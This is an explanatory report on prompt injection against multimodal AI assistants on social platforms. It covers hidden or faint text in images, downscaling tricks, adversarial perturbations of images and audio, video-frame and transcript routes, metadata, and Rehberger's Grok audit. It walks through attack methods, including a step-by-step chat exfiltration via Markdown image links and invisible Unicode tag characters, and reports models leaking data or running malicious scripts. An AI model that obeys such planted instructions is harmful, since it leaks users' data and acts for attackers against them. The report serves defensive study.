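A person sees a picture on a screen, while a model receives it as numbers, often after software has resized it. Attackers can exploit this difference by adding text too faint or small for people to notice, or by arranging pixels so that text appears only when software shrinks the picture. They can also do it without any text, by changing many pixels by tiny amounts computed to push the model toward a particular output.

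### From pixels to the model's input

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has values from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Models accept pictures only up to a certain size, so software usually shrinks a large photo first. The model then divides the picture into small square patches. If the patches are 14 pixels wide, a common choice, a 336 by 336 picture has 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576.

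*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical next steps. A vision encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A second component converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for text. The model then receives the converted vectors and the vectors for the user's words in a single input sequence.

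Models process words in a picture the same way as the rest of the image and don't need a separate program to recognize the letters. They learn to read during training, from many signs, screenshots and documents paired with text. A photo of a "closed" sign therefore gives the language model much the same information as the typed word "closed", so an instruction in a picture can affect the answer as a typed one can.

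Instructions in images seem to influence models less than typed ones. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, found that leading commercial models mostly ignored plain written instructions in an image when the user had asked about something else. They suggest that models get less training in following instructions from images, and may treat words in an image as part of the document rather than as instructions. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the low success rates they measured.

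### Faint, small or out-of-the-way text

Users began testing this soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collects three early examples. In the first, by Meet Patel, plainly visible text told the model to say hello instead of describing the image, and it did. The second, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, was a cartoon robot with instructions in its speech bubbles. The model followed them and put a summary of the user's conversation into a web address on Rehberger's server. The chat window then tried to load a picture from that address, which sent the summary to the server.

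Riley Goodside's image looked like a blank white square but contained off-white text. When he asked the model what the image said, it replied that it didn't know and mentioned a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora, as the hidden text had instructed.

Faint lettering works because people have trouble seeing a difference of a few brightness levels, while the encoder receives the exact values. But fainter letters also give the encoder a weaker signal. Nagaraja and colleagues measured this trade-off by trying to make GPT-4-turbo output a fixed word instead of describing photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

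Researchers tested 12 wordings of an instruction in bright purple text in the middle of a picture, and these succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts. They then shrank the text, using the eight best wordings. None of 800 attempts worked at the smallest of five sizes, but 303 did at the largest, which was still less than a third of the original size.

Color mattered as much as size. When the researchers blended each letter into the pixels behind it, at most 10% of attempts succeeded. The best method used a single color slightly different from the average color of a smooth area, such as pavement. This worked in 41% of attempts, and in 64% when the text also mentioned the objects in the photo. If the color matched the average exactly, the rate fell to 18%. The researchers estimated visual distortion from differences in pixel values, which doesn't show how many people would have noticed the text.

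These figures probably overstate the danger to a social-platform assistant. The model received only the image, with no user question to compete with the hidden text. GPT-4-turbo is also an old model, and making a model output a fixed word is much easier than making it do something harmful.

In a harder test, Chen and colleagues added one line of text to the top of 100 pictures of documents, each paired with a real question about its contents. In one version, the attacker wanted the model to call a tool the user hadn't asked for, with exactly the right name and details. In the other, the attacker wanted the model to reveal a personal detail from the developer's instructions, which told the model to keep it secret.

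Their line of text supplied the beginning of the answer the attacker wanted instead of describing a task. A model can reproduce that beginning and still go on to answer the user's question. A second model then rewrote the line in response to the target model's answers, with up to 1,600 attempts per picture. The table shows how often the target model made the attacker's tool call.

| Target model | Plain written instruction | Tuned line, high contrast | Tuned line, lowest contrast | Tuned line, smallest size |
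|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 77% | 76% |

The tuned line was even better at extracting personal details. It succeeded 90% to 99% of the time on these three models, while plain instructions never worked. A strong attack through an image was therefore possible against leading models in 2026, but on two of the three it depended on text that people could easily read, and making the line faint or tiny almost entirely stopped it.

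Gemini followed the faint line almost as often as the clear one, so the trade-off that Nagaraja and colleagues found seems to vary a lot between models. Faint text might also have worked better if the researchers had tuned the wording for low contrast, since they appear to have reused lines tuned at full contrast.

Visible text can also go unnoticed. Someone scrolling quickly might overlook a short line at the top edge of a picture. The line's position also affected the results. GPT-5.5 made the attacker's call in 47% of cases when the line was at the top, 14% when it was on the left and none when it was in the center.

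In July 2026, the security company DeepKeep announced a similar attack called InkJect. According to *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026), the attack affected GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker puts an image with nearly invisible text in a public code repository, and a model retrieves the image while working on a programming task. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page on a website. The model also added a login system with an administrator account, which would have given the attacker access to the site.

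The article is based on DeepKeep's own statements. It reports that success varied between models but gives no rates, so InkJect is hard to compare with the other studies. For social networks, how the image arrived is more relevant than the coding task, because the user never uploaded or opened the picture. A social-platform assistant that searches posts could encounter an image the same way.

DeepKeep also says that models that refused an attack in typed text obeyed it in an image. Chen and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of OpenClaw, the AI agent in which Seo and colleagues planted opinions. When the agent ran on GPT-5.5, typed attacks never succeeded, but attacks that combined a typed message with an image succeeded in 90% of cases. These findings are compatible with the low success rates for plain pictured instructions, because models may be less inclined to obey text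 in images while developers have also put less work into defending against image attacks.

### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

The second method hides text in the full-size picture and relies on resizing to reveal it. To shrink a picture, software replaces each block of pixels with a single pixel. The simplest approach keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest.

Suppose that software shrinks a gray picture of nine by nine pixels to three by three by keeping the middle pixel of each block. In this grid, 0 is black and 200 is light gray:

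```
200 200 200   200 200 200   200 200 200
200   0 200   200 200 200   200 200 200
200 200 200   200 200 200   200 200 200

200 200 200   200 200 200   200 200 200
200   0 200   200 200 200   200 200 200
200 200 200   200 200 200   200 200 200

200 200 200   200 200 200   200 200 200
200   0 200   200   0 200   200   0 200
200 200 200   200 200 200   200 200 200
```

The full picture is light gray with five scattered black dots. The small one is:

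```
  0 200 200
  0 200 200
  0   0   0
```

The dots have become a solid letter L. They made up 5 of the 81 original pixels and now make up 5 of 9. This effect is called aliasing. When samples are too far apart to capture a pattern, they can produce a different one that wasn't visible before.

Other ways of shrinking are harder to exploit. If the software averaged each block, the blocks with a dot would come out at about 178 and the others at 200, leaving only a faint L. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some more weight than others. An attacker can mainly change the pixels with the most weight and hide the changes in a dark part of the picture.

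In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that this worked on real products. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* lists Google's Gemini on the web and through its API, Gemini CLI (a command-line version), Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's assistant. None of these is a social-platform assistant. The researchers first had to work out how each product shrank its images, because even the same shrinking method can differ slightly between software libraries.

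Their main demonstration used Gemini CLI connected to Zapier, a service that links apps together. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and the software shrank it without showing the result. The model then followed text that had appeared in the smaller version and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

In the demonstration, the image carried the instruction to the model, but the model could send the data only because the connection to Zapier approved every action without asking the user. Trail of Bits described this setting as the default. If the software had asked for confirmation, the user would have had a chance to stop the email. The firm published no success rates.

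*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) measured how often its attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Software that adjusted the picture after each response from the model succeeded in 84.5% of attempts across several degrees of shrinking, while fixed pictures succeeded in 32.1% on average. An attacker who can test a picture repeatedly on the target therefore has a large advantage.

A related method uses larger patterns than the dots in the grid. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes generated pictures of textured scenes, such as woven cloth or dense leaves, in which the texture forms letters. The letters can become readable when the picture is shrunk, much as some optical illusions become clear from across the room. An attack counted as successful if the model could not find the text at 512 by 512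 pixels but could after shrinking. This criterion is based only on what the model reports, so people might still have noticed the letters.

The researchers tested 300 pictures on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. The attack's average success rate fell from 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels to 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. A 64-pixel picture is about the size of a small icon, and an assistant that shrank pictures that far could hardly answer questions about them. The attack therefore seems impractical against an assistant that receives pictures at a reasonable size.

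These rates also show only how often the models could read the hidden text, not how often they would follow it, because the researchers had asked them what text they could see. In a separate test with web-browsing agents, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden text in 67.67% of cases but acted in the attacker's favor in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33% in the baseline condition. GPT-4o acted in the attacker's favor in 3.67% of cases, compared with 1.67% at baseline. If each agent had one run per picture, these increases amount to five extra runs out of 300 for Gemini 3 Flash and six for GPT-4o.

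### Adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation contains no readable text at any size. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture and looks for a set of small changes that makes a particular output more likely. In general form, the problem is:

**Minimize L(M(x + δ, q), t), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.**

Here x is the picture, δ is the set of changes, q is the user's question, M is the model and t is the attacker's target output. The loss L is a number that gets smaller as t becomes more likely. The limit ε is the most that any pixel value can change. With a limit of 16, for example, a pixel value of 120 can move only between 104 and 136.

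Attackers who have the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate how a slight change in each pixel value would affect the loss. They shift every value a little in the direction that lowers the loss, cut back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat. A color picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, so many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect. To make the picture work with questions they can't predict, attackers can minimize the average loss over many likely questions.

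*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, July 2023) used this approach on LLaVA and PandaGPT, two models with public weights. The models followed the hidden instruction and still answered questions about the picture correctly, so a user might not have suspected anything. In one version, the hidden instruction became part of the conversation and could also influence later answers.

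Bailey and colleagues published *Image Hijacks* the same year, and two later papers describe its results differently. Chen and colleagues credit it with forcing exact outputs from models whose weights the attacker had. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, write that the method failed to force a specific string when the change to each pixel was limited. Both accounts could be right if success depended on how strict the limit was.

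The bigger obstacle for an attacker is that companies don't publish the weights of most commercial models, so the attacker has to compute the changes on another model and hope they also work on the target. Ding and colleagues tried to make this more likely by combining a perturbation with a faint text overlay, keeping the total change to each pixel value within 16. They computed the changes using three public image encoders.

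They first asked commercial models to describe a picture, and tried to make them output a chosen sentence instead. The success rate was 74% on GPT-4o, 53% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 2.5 and 7% on Claude 4.5. However, an attempt counted as a success if a judging model scored the answer's similarity to the target sentence above just 0.3. The average score for GPT-5 was 0.25, so many of these answers probably matched the target only loosely.

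A second test, in which the target was a short wrong answer to a question, is more convincing. The attack succeeded in 58% of cases on GPT-5. The average similarity was 0.576, so nearly all the successes must have been close matches. Claude 4.5 gave the wrong answer in only 2% of cases. Removing the text overlay reduced success on GPT-4o in the first test from 74% to 54%.

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues presented an attack meant to change which question the model answers. The user might ask about one thing, and the model would respond as if asked "What is the animal in the picture?" about a picture of a sheep. The researchers worked on both the model's final output and its internal state, which they made resemble the one it would have had with the attacker's question and picture. They targeted the middle layers, where they found that information from the picture and the question combines.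 The choice of layers made only a small difference. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 90.16% of the time with the middle layers, 89.20% with early ones and 87.25% with the last ones.

Across six models and three sets of images, the average success rate was 66.36%, but the test conditions favored the attack. All six models have public weights, and most are old. The attacker knew the user's exact question. For each target, the researchers also reported the result from whichever source model worked best, which a real attacker might not know in advance. On Qwen2.5-VL, the most recent of the six, success ranged from 13% to 29%, even though the source was its predecessor, Qwen2-VL.

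Chen and colleagues then tested perturbations on newer commercial models, using their two harmful goals. The method from Ding and colleagues never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.7, and its highest success rate was 10%, for tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues also built a stronger attack, which they computed on three public models with no limit on how visible the changes could be, but it failed every time.

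They argue that a long, exact output is much harder to transfer than a wrong label. A classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories has 1,000 possible answers, whereas a model that writes text has an enormous number, and one misspelled name makes a tool call fail. This would explain why the same method can make GPT-5 give a short wrong answer but can hardly ever make its successors produce an exact tool call. On a social network, a short wrong answer could be enough to cause harm, for example when someone asks whether a photo is genuine.

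### Would these images work on a social platform?

An attacker on a social network usually can't see the assistant's weights or control what the platform does to an upload. Platforms commonly resize and recompress images, often as JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail. The three methods differ in how well they work under these conditions.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Transfer to other models | Effect of JPEG compression in tests |
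|---|---|---|---|
| Faint or small text | Nothing special, though repeated tries on the target help | Visible lines tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Visible lines fell from 47% to 21% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 65% on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Text revealed by shrinking | Knowledge of how the product shrinks pictures, or many tries | Textures selected with one model worked on four others, at 54% to 63%, but only at 64 pixels | Textures were unaffected (68% before, 69% after); no figures for the pixel method of Trail of Bits |
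| Adversarial perturbation | The model's weights, or those of a similar model | 13% to 96% between public models; 0% to 10% on 2026 commercial models with harmful goals | Success on public models fell to between 6% and 25% |

Readable text seems the most practical choice for an attacker because it requires no access to the model's weights, and letters large enough for a model to read tend to survive moderate compression. Perturbations lose much of their effect under JPEG compression, which discards some of the fine detail they depend on. On BLIP-2, one of the older public models, compression cut the success rate of Yang and colleagues' attack from 96% to 9% on one set of images.

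The pixel method that Trail of Bits used is probably fragile too. If a platform shrinks an upload before storing it and the assistant's software then shrinks it again, the attacker would have to design the picture for the first step, or for both. The textures survive because their letters are made of large light and dark areas, but they need extreme shrinking to work.

The compression used in these tests may differ from what a platform applies, and the attackers hadn't designed their images specifically to survive compression. Yang and colleagues designed theirs to withstand scaling, rotation, blur and noise, but compression still weakened the attack considerably. An attacker who also designed for JPEG compression might do better.

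None of these studies tested a picture posted on X, Facebook, Instagram or Threads with the platform's own assistant. The closest is a test by Chen and colleagues on Discord, a chat platform. They connected an OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to a channel, then sent it one image and one text message as an untrusted user. The agent rewrote one of its own configuration files, and a follow-up message got it to download and run a malicious script. This shows that such an image can still work after being sent through a real chat service. But OpenClaw is an agent that anyone can install, and it had control over files on its owner's computer. Grok and Meta AI presumably don't have that control when they answer a question about a post.

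How an image reaches the model may also matter. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues included each image in the user's message. They expect the attack to be weaker when a tool call returns the image, because developers train models to give tool results less authority. They did not test this. A social-platform assistant might receive images either way, since a user can upload one or the assistant can fetch it from a post.

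Visible attacks could also be easier to overlook on social networks. A line of instructions looks out of place at the top of a scanned form, but memes and screenshots are full of text that people rarely read in full.

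## How do instructions get in through video, sound and metadata?

Most models can't take in a whole video, so software first extracts still frames and may add the sound, a transcript of the speech, and text stored with the post, such as the title, description or card fields. An attacker can put an instruction in any of these, and it may not appear in the others. For example, checking every frame won't reveal an instruction that exists only in the transcript.

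### Which frames does the model see?

Every frame takes up space in the model's input. A frame takes 258 tokens, according to older Gemini documentation quoted in Anand's *How does Gemini process videos?* At one frame per second, a two-minute video would need about 31,000 tokens for its frames alone, while 16 frames would need about 4,100.

Many video models therefore take only 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced frames, however long the video is, according to Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*. Suppose that software takes 16 frames from a two-minute video, including the first and the last. The 16 frames have 15 gaps between them, so they are 120 / 15 = 8 seconds apart. An attacker now inserts a card of text that stays on screen for 3 seconds, at a random point. The model sees the card only if a sampled frame falls within those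 3 seconds:

**Chance of being sampled ≈ length of card / gap between frames = 3 / 8 = 37.5%**

With 8 frames the chance would be about 17.5%, and with 32 about 77.5%. The true figures are slightly lower because the card can't run past the end of the video. Sampling one frame per second always captures the card, in about three frames.

Gemini samples video at one frame per second by default, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Outsiders can't calculate whether Grok or Meta AI would capture a briefly shown text card without knowing how those assistants sample video. APIYI, a company that resells access to models, reports in its guide *video understanding* that several GPT and Grok models correctly described a clip from four frames. Four frames from a two-minute video would miss most cards shown for three seconds.

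Sparse sampling does little to stop an attacker who doesn't mind viewers seeing the text, because text that stays up for 8 seconds is certain to be sampled in this example. It matters more when the attacker wants to hide the text from viewers. One frame of a 30-frames-per-second video lasts about 33 milliseconds, too short for most people to read the text. If the text is in a single random frame, a model that samples one frame per second has a 1 in 30 chance of seeing it. But evenly spaced sampling is predictable, so an attacker who knew the sampling times could put the text in a frame that will be sampled. Software could prevent this by varying the times.

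The main risk for a defender is that the scanner and the assistant sample different frames. A scanner that checks 16 frames would miss about 62.5% of the three-second cards that an assistant sampling every second is certain to receive. The safest approach is to scan exactly the frames the assistant will receive.

A model can also receive a frame and ignore what is in it. Cao and colleagues inserted clips of violence, crime and pornography into ordinary videos and asked five open models about the videos. When a 4-second clip replaced part of the video, the models' answers omitted it in 91% to 100% of cases on average, depending on the type of content. Many of those clips may have fallen between the sampled frames. But when the researchers laid a half-transparent clip over every frame, the answers still omitted it in 82% to 93% of cases.

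The researchers also attribute the omissions to two further steps. Models often merge neighboring patches of a frame to save space, for example by reducing a 14 by 14 grid to 7 by 7, which blurs small details. The language model also tends to give visual information too little weight when it writes the answer. These results cover content that models left out, so they don't show how often a model would obey an instruction in a frame.

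Researchers have run far fewer controlled tests of instructions in video than in images. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) inserted a 3-second clip of written instructions into videos. An undefended model carried out the instructions in 28.2% of cases, compared with 25.1% for images.

Instead of spacing frames evenly, some newer systems score each frame for its relevance to the user's question and keep only the best. This selection can also be manipulated. In *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) made small pixel changes that gave harmful frames low scores, so the model never received them. Someone planting an instruction would instead want its frame to score highly for the questions people are likely to ask.

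Google has added an optional mode to Gemini that lets the model move around a video's timeline and load only the frames, sound or transcript it needs, according to a September 2026 log of documentation changes by Tech Dev Notes (2026). In this mode, an instruction late in a video might reach the model for one question but not another. A platform that tested the video with only one question could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

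### Transcripts and spoken instructions

Transcripts were an early route for prompt injection. In May 2023 Johann Rehberger added instructions to the end of the transcript for one of his own YouTube videos. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* reported that when he asked ChatGPT to summarize the video, ChatGPT followed the instructions, told a joke and called itself a genie. It had fetched the transcript through a plugin, an add-on made by another company. Embrace the Red's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, Rehberger's own account, describes the result as the video's owner taking over the chat session. Willison (2023) called it the first attack of this kind on a ChatGPT plugin that he had seen in the wild.

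The instructions were in the transcript file, so a viewer would have heard nothing unusual in the video. An attacker has less control when the platform produces the transcript by speech recognition, because the words have to be in the audio and the software may mishear or omit some of them.

Spoken instructions seem to be much less effective when the model receives them as sound rather than as a transcript. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave models documents containing instructions to call a tool that the user hadn't asked for. They presented the same documents as typed text and as synthetic speech without a transcript. The attack success rate was 27.3% for text and 1.3% for speech with GPT-Audio Mini, and 50.5% and 15.8% with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Both models could still answer most questions about the spoken documents, so they had understood the words but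 followed the instructions less often.

Presenting the attacks as pictures of text had a similar effect. Their success rate fell from 100% to 64.3% on Grok 4.3, from 98.2% to 55.4% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 75.0% to zero on GPT-5.4 mini. The attacks didn't work better as images than as text on any of the ten models tested. These results make DeepKeep's claim that models obeyed instructions in an image after refusing them as text look more like an exception than the rule. However, the attacks tested were fixed and weren't designed for images.

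Zhang and colleagues think the gap exists because developers teach models to follow instructions mostly with typed examples. To test this, they compared models before and after that training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate rose from 2.4% to 69.0% for text but only from zero to 4.8% for images. This supports the explanation that Chen, Tsai and colleagues offered for the weakness of plain instructions in pictures. The protection could therefore disappear as developers train models to follow spoken or pictured instructions.

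A platform could also lose this protection by transcribing speech before giving it to the model. The attacker's words would then arrive as text, which models are more likely to obey. None of these experiments directly compared speech with its transcript, but the results suggest that platforms should treat a transcript as at least as risky as the original audio.

### Speech that misleads without giving an order

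Spoken audio misleads models more effectively than it gets them to follow instructions. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added a synthetic voice to videos without changing the picture. In their main test, the voice repeatedly stated a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about the video. They also tried putting the wrong answer in on-screen text and in the text prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer.

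| Model | No attack | Speech | On-screen text | Typed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 32.2% | 41.0% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 43.4% | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.6% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.7% | 60.6% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

Typed text has no consistent advantage here. This fits the idea that models treat speech and pictures mainly as information, since a model only has to believe a false statement, not obey it. Most of these attacks, like the planted comments in the OpenClaw study, contain no instruction for a detector to find.

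The test favored the attacker, who knew the exact question and the possible answers. When the voice just named the wrong object and the question was about what was visible, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the attacker's answer in only 0.76% of cases. An attacker on a social network usually can't know the question in advance, but some questions are easy to guess. For example, an attacker could expect someone to ask whether a video is genuine and include a voice that states the answer.

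The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as a moderator of harmful YouTube videos. It labeled 26.2% of them harmful without an attack, but only 8.0% when a voice called the video safe and told the model which label to return. This attack did include an instruction. But the model was already a poor moderator, and in a follow-up test the same voice also made it wrongly label harmless videos as harmful less often.

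Chen and Ghadiyaram asked 16 people to listen for the added voice at different volumes. At full volume, the listeners always noticed it, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the attacker's answer in 54.7% of cases. At an eighth of that volume, listeners noticed a voice in 69.6% of ratings but understood every word in only 4.3%, and the attack succeeded in 32.3% of cases. At the lowest volume, they missed the voice in 77.3% of ratings, but the attack succeeded in only 21.9% of cases, compared with 18.3% when the voice was silent.

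There was a clear trade-off between stealth and success, as with faint text in pictures. The middle volume may be the most worrying on a social network, where a muffled voice under music would not seem strange. Many people also scroll with the sound off, so an attacker might not need to hide the voice from them.

### Perturbed sound

Adversarial perturbations can be added to sound as well as pictures. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues did this on two models in 2023, but the changes were audible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, developed a less noticeable method called AudioHijack. It filters short stretches of a recording so that the changes sound like a room's natural echo.

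The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask. The researchers computed each perturbation with 100 sample requests and tested it with 100 others. They tried to make 13 public models take six kinds of action, such as refusing the request, giving out a phishing link or calling a tool. Average success rates for the six kinds ranged from 79% to 96%. SpeechGPT was much harder to attack, apparently because it converts sound into only 1,000 different tokens, which leaves the attacker less room for fine adjustments.

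A perturbation can work even if it covers only part of the recording. On Gemma-3n, the smallest model, perturbing 15 seconds of a one-minute clip made the model respond that it couldn't hear the audio in 97% of cases. In a ten-minute clip, the rate was 58% with a 15-second perturbed segment and 89% with a 30-second one.

As with images, the main obstacle is that the attacker needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. The researchers computed the perturbations on public models and used them to attack three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Where the public model was a version of the agent's own, success ranged from 52% to 98%, depending on the attacker's goal. On Mistral's Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder as the public model but a different language model, success ranged from 14% to 65% and was lowest for phishing links. These rates are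 somewhat inflated because the researchers used only recordings that had already worked on the public models.

Compression weakens perturbed pictures and might weaken perturbed sound too. But Chen, Wang and colleagues found that filtering, resampling and similar distortions were poor ways to detect their perturbed recordings. They suspect the distortions left most of the perturbation intact.

Attackers can also play sound near a user's microphone. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed hidden instructions with a user's own speech and tested 11 models. The average success rate on Gemini 3 Pro was 69.1%. These attacks threaten phones and other devices that listen continuously. The results tell us little about sound in a post, partly because some of the attacks rely on a microphone to distort ultrasound into speech, and software that reads a video file directly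 doesn't use a microphone.

### Does the metadata reach the model?

Text in a metadata field can affect an answer only if software passes it to the model. A multimodal model normally receives a photo's pixels, which don't include its EXIF data. A person who finds an instruction in the EXIF data may overlook this and assume that an assistant looking at the photo will read it.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in criminal investigations, where a suspect might plant text on a device that an AI assistant will later examine. One of its tables compares what software tools, human examiners and models can see in a typical setup. Tools can read EXIF fields, while a person who simply opens the picture doesn't see them. A model can read the fields if the software extracts them as text, but not if the software passes on only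 the image data.

The same question applies to other metadata on a social network.

| Type of metadata | How it could reach the model | Where it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| File metadata | Software reads the fields and adds them to the prompt as text | The platform removes the fields on upload, or passes on only pixels |
| Card fields | The platform includes the post's stored data in the prompt | Software passes on only the caption and media |
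| Preview metadata | The prompt includes the link preview, or the assistant opens the page and its software keeps the header tags | Software ignores the preview, or keeps only the page's visible text |

Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and X generally remove location and camera fields from the copies of photos that other users can download, mainly for privacy. The details vary by platform and file type. Chat services may leave a file unchanged when a user sends it as a document instead of a photo.

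The assistant may still receive metadata fields that the platform removes from the public copy. A platform can read the metadata before removing it, for example to label pictures made with AI, and store the result with the post. If software then adds that information to the prompt, the text reaches the model. Inspecting a downloaded photo can't rule this out, so the platform would have to check what its assistant receives.

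There is little evidence for attacks through file metadata. Breitinger and colleagues include EXIF in their analysis, but their demonstrations used ordinary text files. They show the condition a metadata attack would have to meet but do not report a success rate for one.

Card fields are a more practical route, since the "From:" line reached Grok in the September 2025 campaign. Other fields may not. A platform might include a video's title in the prompt but leave out its alt text, and it could change which fields it includes without visibly changing the post.

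An assistant can get preview metadata from the preview stored by the platform or by opening the link when a user asks. The platform can scan the stored preview in advance. If the assistant opens the link, the site's owner may have changed the tags since the platform built the preview, so that scan may miss the new text. Software that converts web pages to plain text may also drop the header, so the tags never reach the model.

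Text about a picture or video is especially influential when the model can't see the media itself. In one of the forensic demonstrations, Breitinger and colleagues put two photos of rhinoceroses on a disk with a note that claimed they showed triceratopses and told the model to ignore the rhinoceros label. They then asked an assistant running on Gemma-4-12b, a small public model, whether there were any pictures of rhinos. It said no and cited the note. The model could process images, but the software connecting it to the disk delivered every file as text. When the researchers added a tool that provided the pictures themselves, the model pointed out that they contradicted the note. This fix worked on one of the two models they tried.

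APIYI warns that some services silently drop a video and that the model answers anyway. If this happened on a social network, the assistant would have only the caption, transcript and other fields to work from, and the person who posted the video may have written all of them.

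## What other attacks on social-platform assistants are documented?

Most of the attacks through pictures, video and sound took place in laboratories. The documented attacks on assistants that people use on social networks are technically simpler. Nearly all used text, and some used no hidden content. They include crimes, demonstrations by security researchers and a few pranks, and more of them involve Grok than any other assistant.

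### Rehberger's audit of Grok

In December 2024, Johann Rehberger described several weeks of tests on Grok in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. He had taken over a ChatGPT session through a YouTube transcript the year before. All of the Grok tests were demonstrations, and xAI has since replaced the models and changed the apps, so the results are not a guide to what works on Grok today.

Rehberger first asked Grok to analyze another user's post that contained instructions. Grok printed the text and emoji the post called for and gave no summary. Instructions in an image also worked. During the tests, xAI began letting paying users upload PDFs, and Rehberger found that whoever wrote a PDF could control what Grok wrote about it. Because Grok's answers could include clickable links, an attacker could also have used injected instructions to show the user a link to a phishing site, which imitates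 a real site to collect passwords.

In one test, Rehberger tried to start Grok's image generator through an injected instruction, but failed. Grok had few tools at the time, so an injection could do little beyond changing what Grok's answer contained.

Rehberger also hid instructions in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a set of invisible "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters and digits. The model receives them as tokens and may be able to read them. In Rehberger's example, the prompt appeared to ask only what 1+1 is, but hidden characters told Grok to answer 42. Grok could also write in invisible characters, and the version that xAI sold to outside developers behaved the same way.

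Faint text in a picture becomes harder for the model to read as it becomes harder for people to see. Tag characters avoid this trade-off because people can't see them at all and the model receives them in full. But software can find them very easily, since ordinary posts hardly ever contain them, apart from a few flag emoji such as Scotland's. Rehberger recommended that developers remove them from the model's input and output. Microsoft had already fixed the same problem in its Copilot assistant.

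During the tests, xAI started including the user's name, handle and region in Grok's prompt. This made conditional injection possible, in which an attacker writes instructions that apply only to certain people. Rehberger demonstrated this with a PDF about Albert Einstein. When a user called Mike asked for a summary, Grok correctly said that Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany. When Rehberger asked, Grok gave Einstein's birthplace as Seattle and added that Einstein had said the Earth was flat. The PDF also contained instructions for Elon Musk and for users in Canada, which Grok did not follow because Rehberger was neither.

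In a note also titled *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison called this an "interesting new twist". It makes an attack harder to investigate. If someone complains that Grok gave a false answer about a document, a moderator who asks the same question from another account may get a correct one.

### How loading a picture can leak a chat

Rehberger's most serious finding was that an attacker could use Grok for exfiltration in X's iPhone app. The attack worked in five steps.

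1. The attacker puts an instruction in a picture or post, and a user asks Grok about it.
2. Following the instruction, the model includes a picture in its answer. It can do this because chat models format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation in which a short piece of text stands for a picture at a given web address.
3. The model writes the address of the attacker's server and adds private data to the end of it, such as the user's earlier messages.
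4. The app tries to display the picture, so it automatically requests that address.
5. The attacker's server records the request, which includes the added data and the user's IP address.

The user doesn't have to click anything, and the picture doesn't have to exist, because the data is sent in the request for it. Rehberger had already used a picture of a cartoon robot to do the same to GPT-4V in 2023.

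In this attack, the model only writes text and the app sends the data, so an app that refuses to load pictures from unknown servers would stop the leak even if the model followed all of the attacker's instructions. Grok's web version did not leak. Rehberger recommended that xAI restrict the iPhone app with a content security policy, which limits the servers an app can load content from. He also found that a link could carry the data out, but only if the user clicked it.

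xAI at first said it could not reproduce the leak. A few weeks later Rehberger's original demonstration stopped working, and he couldn't tell whether xAI had fixed it or had changed the code for some other reason. He found a way around the change, and three volunteers confirmed it on their own accounts at the first attempt. xAI replied that the problem had no practical impact. It closed all of his reports as "Informational", a label companies use for reports they don't intend to treat as vulnerabilities.

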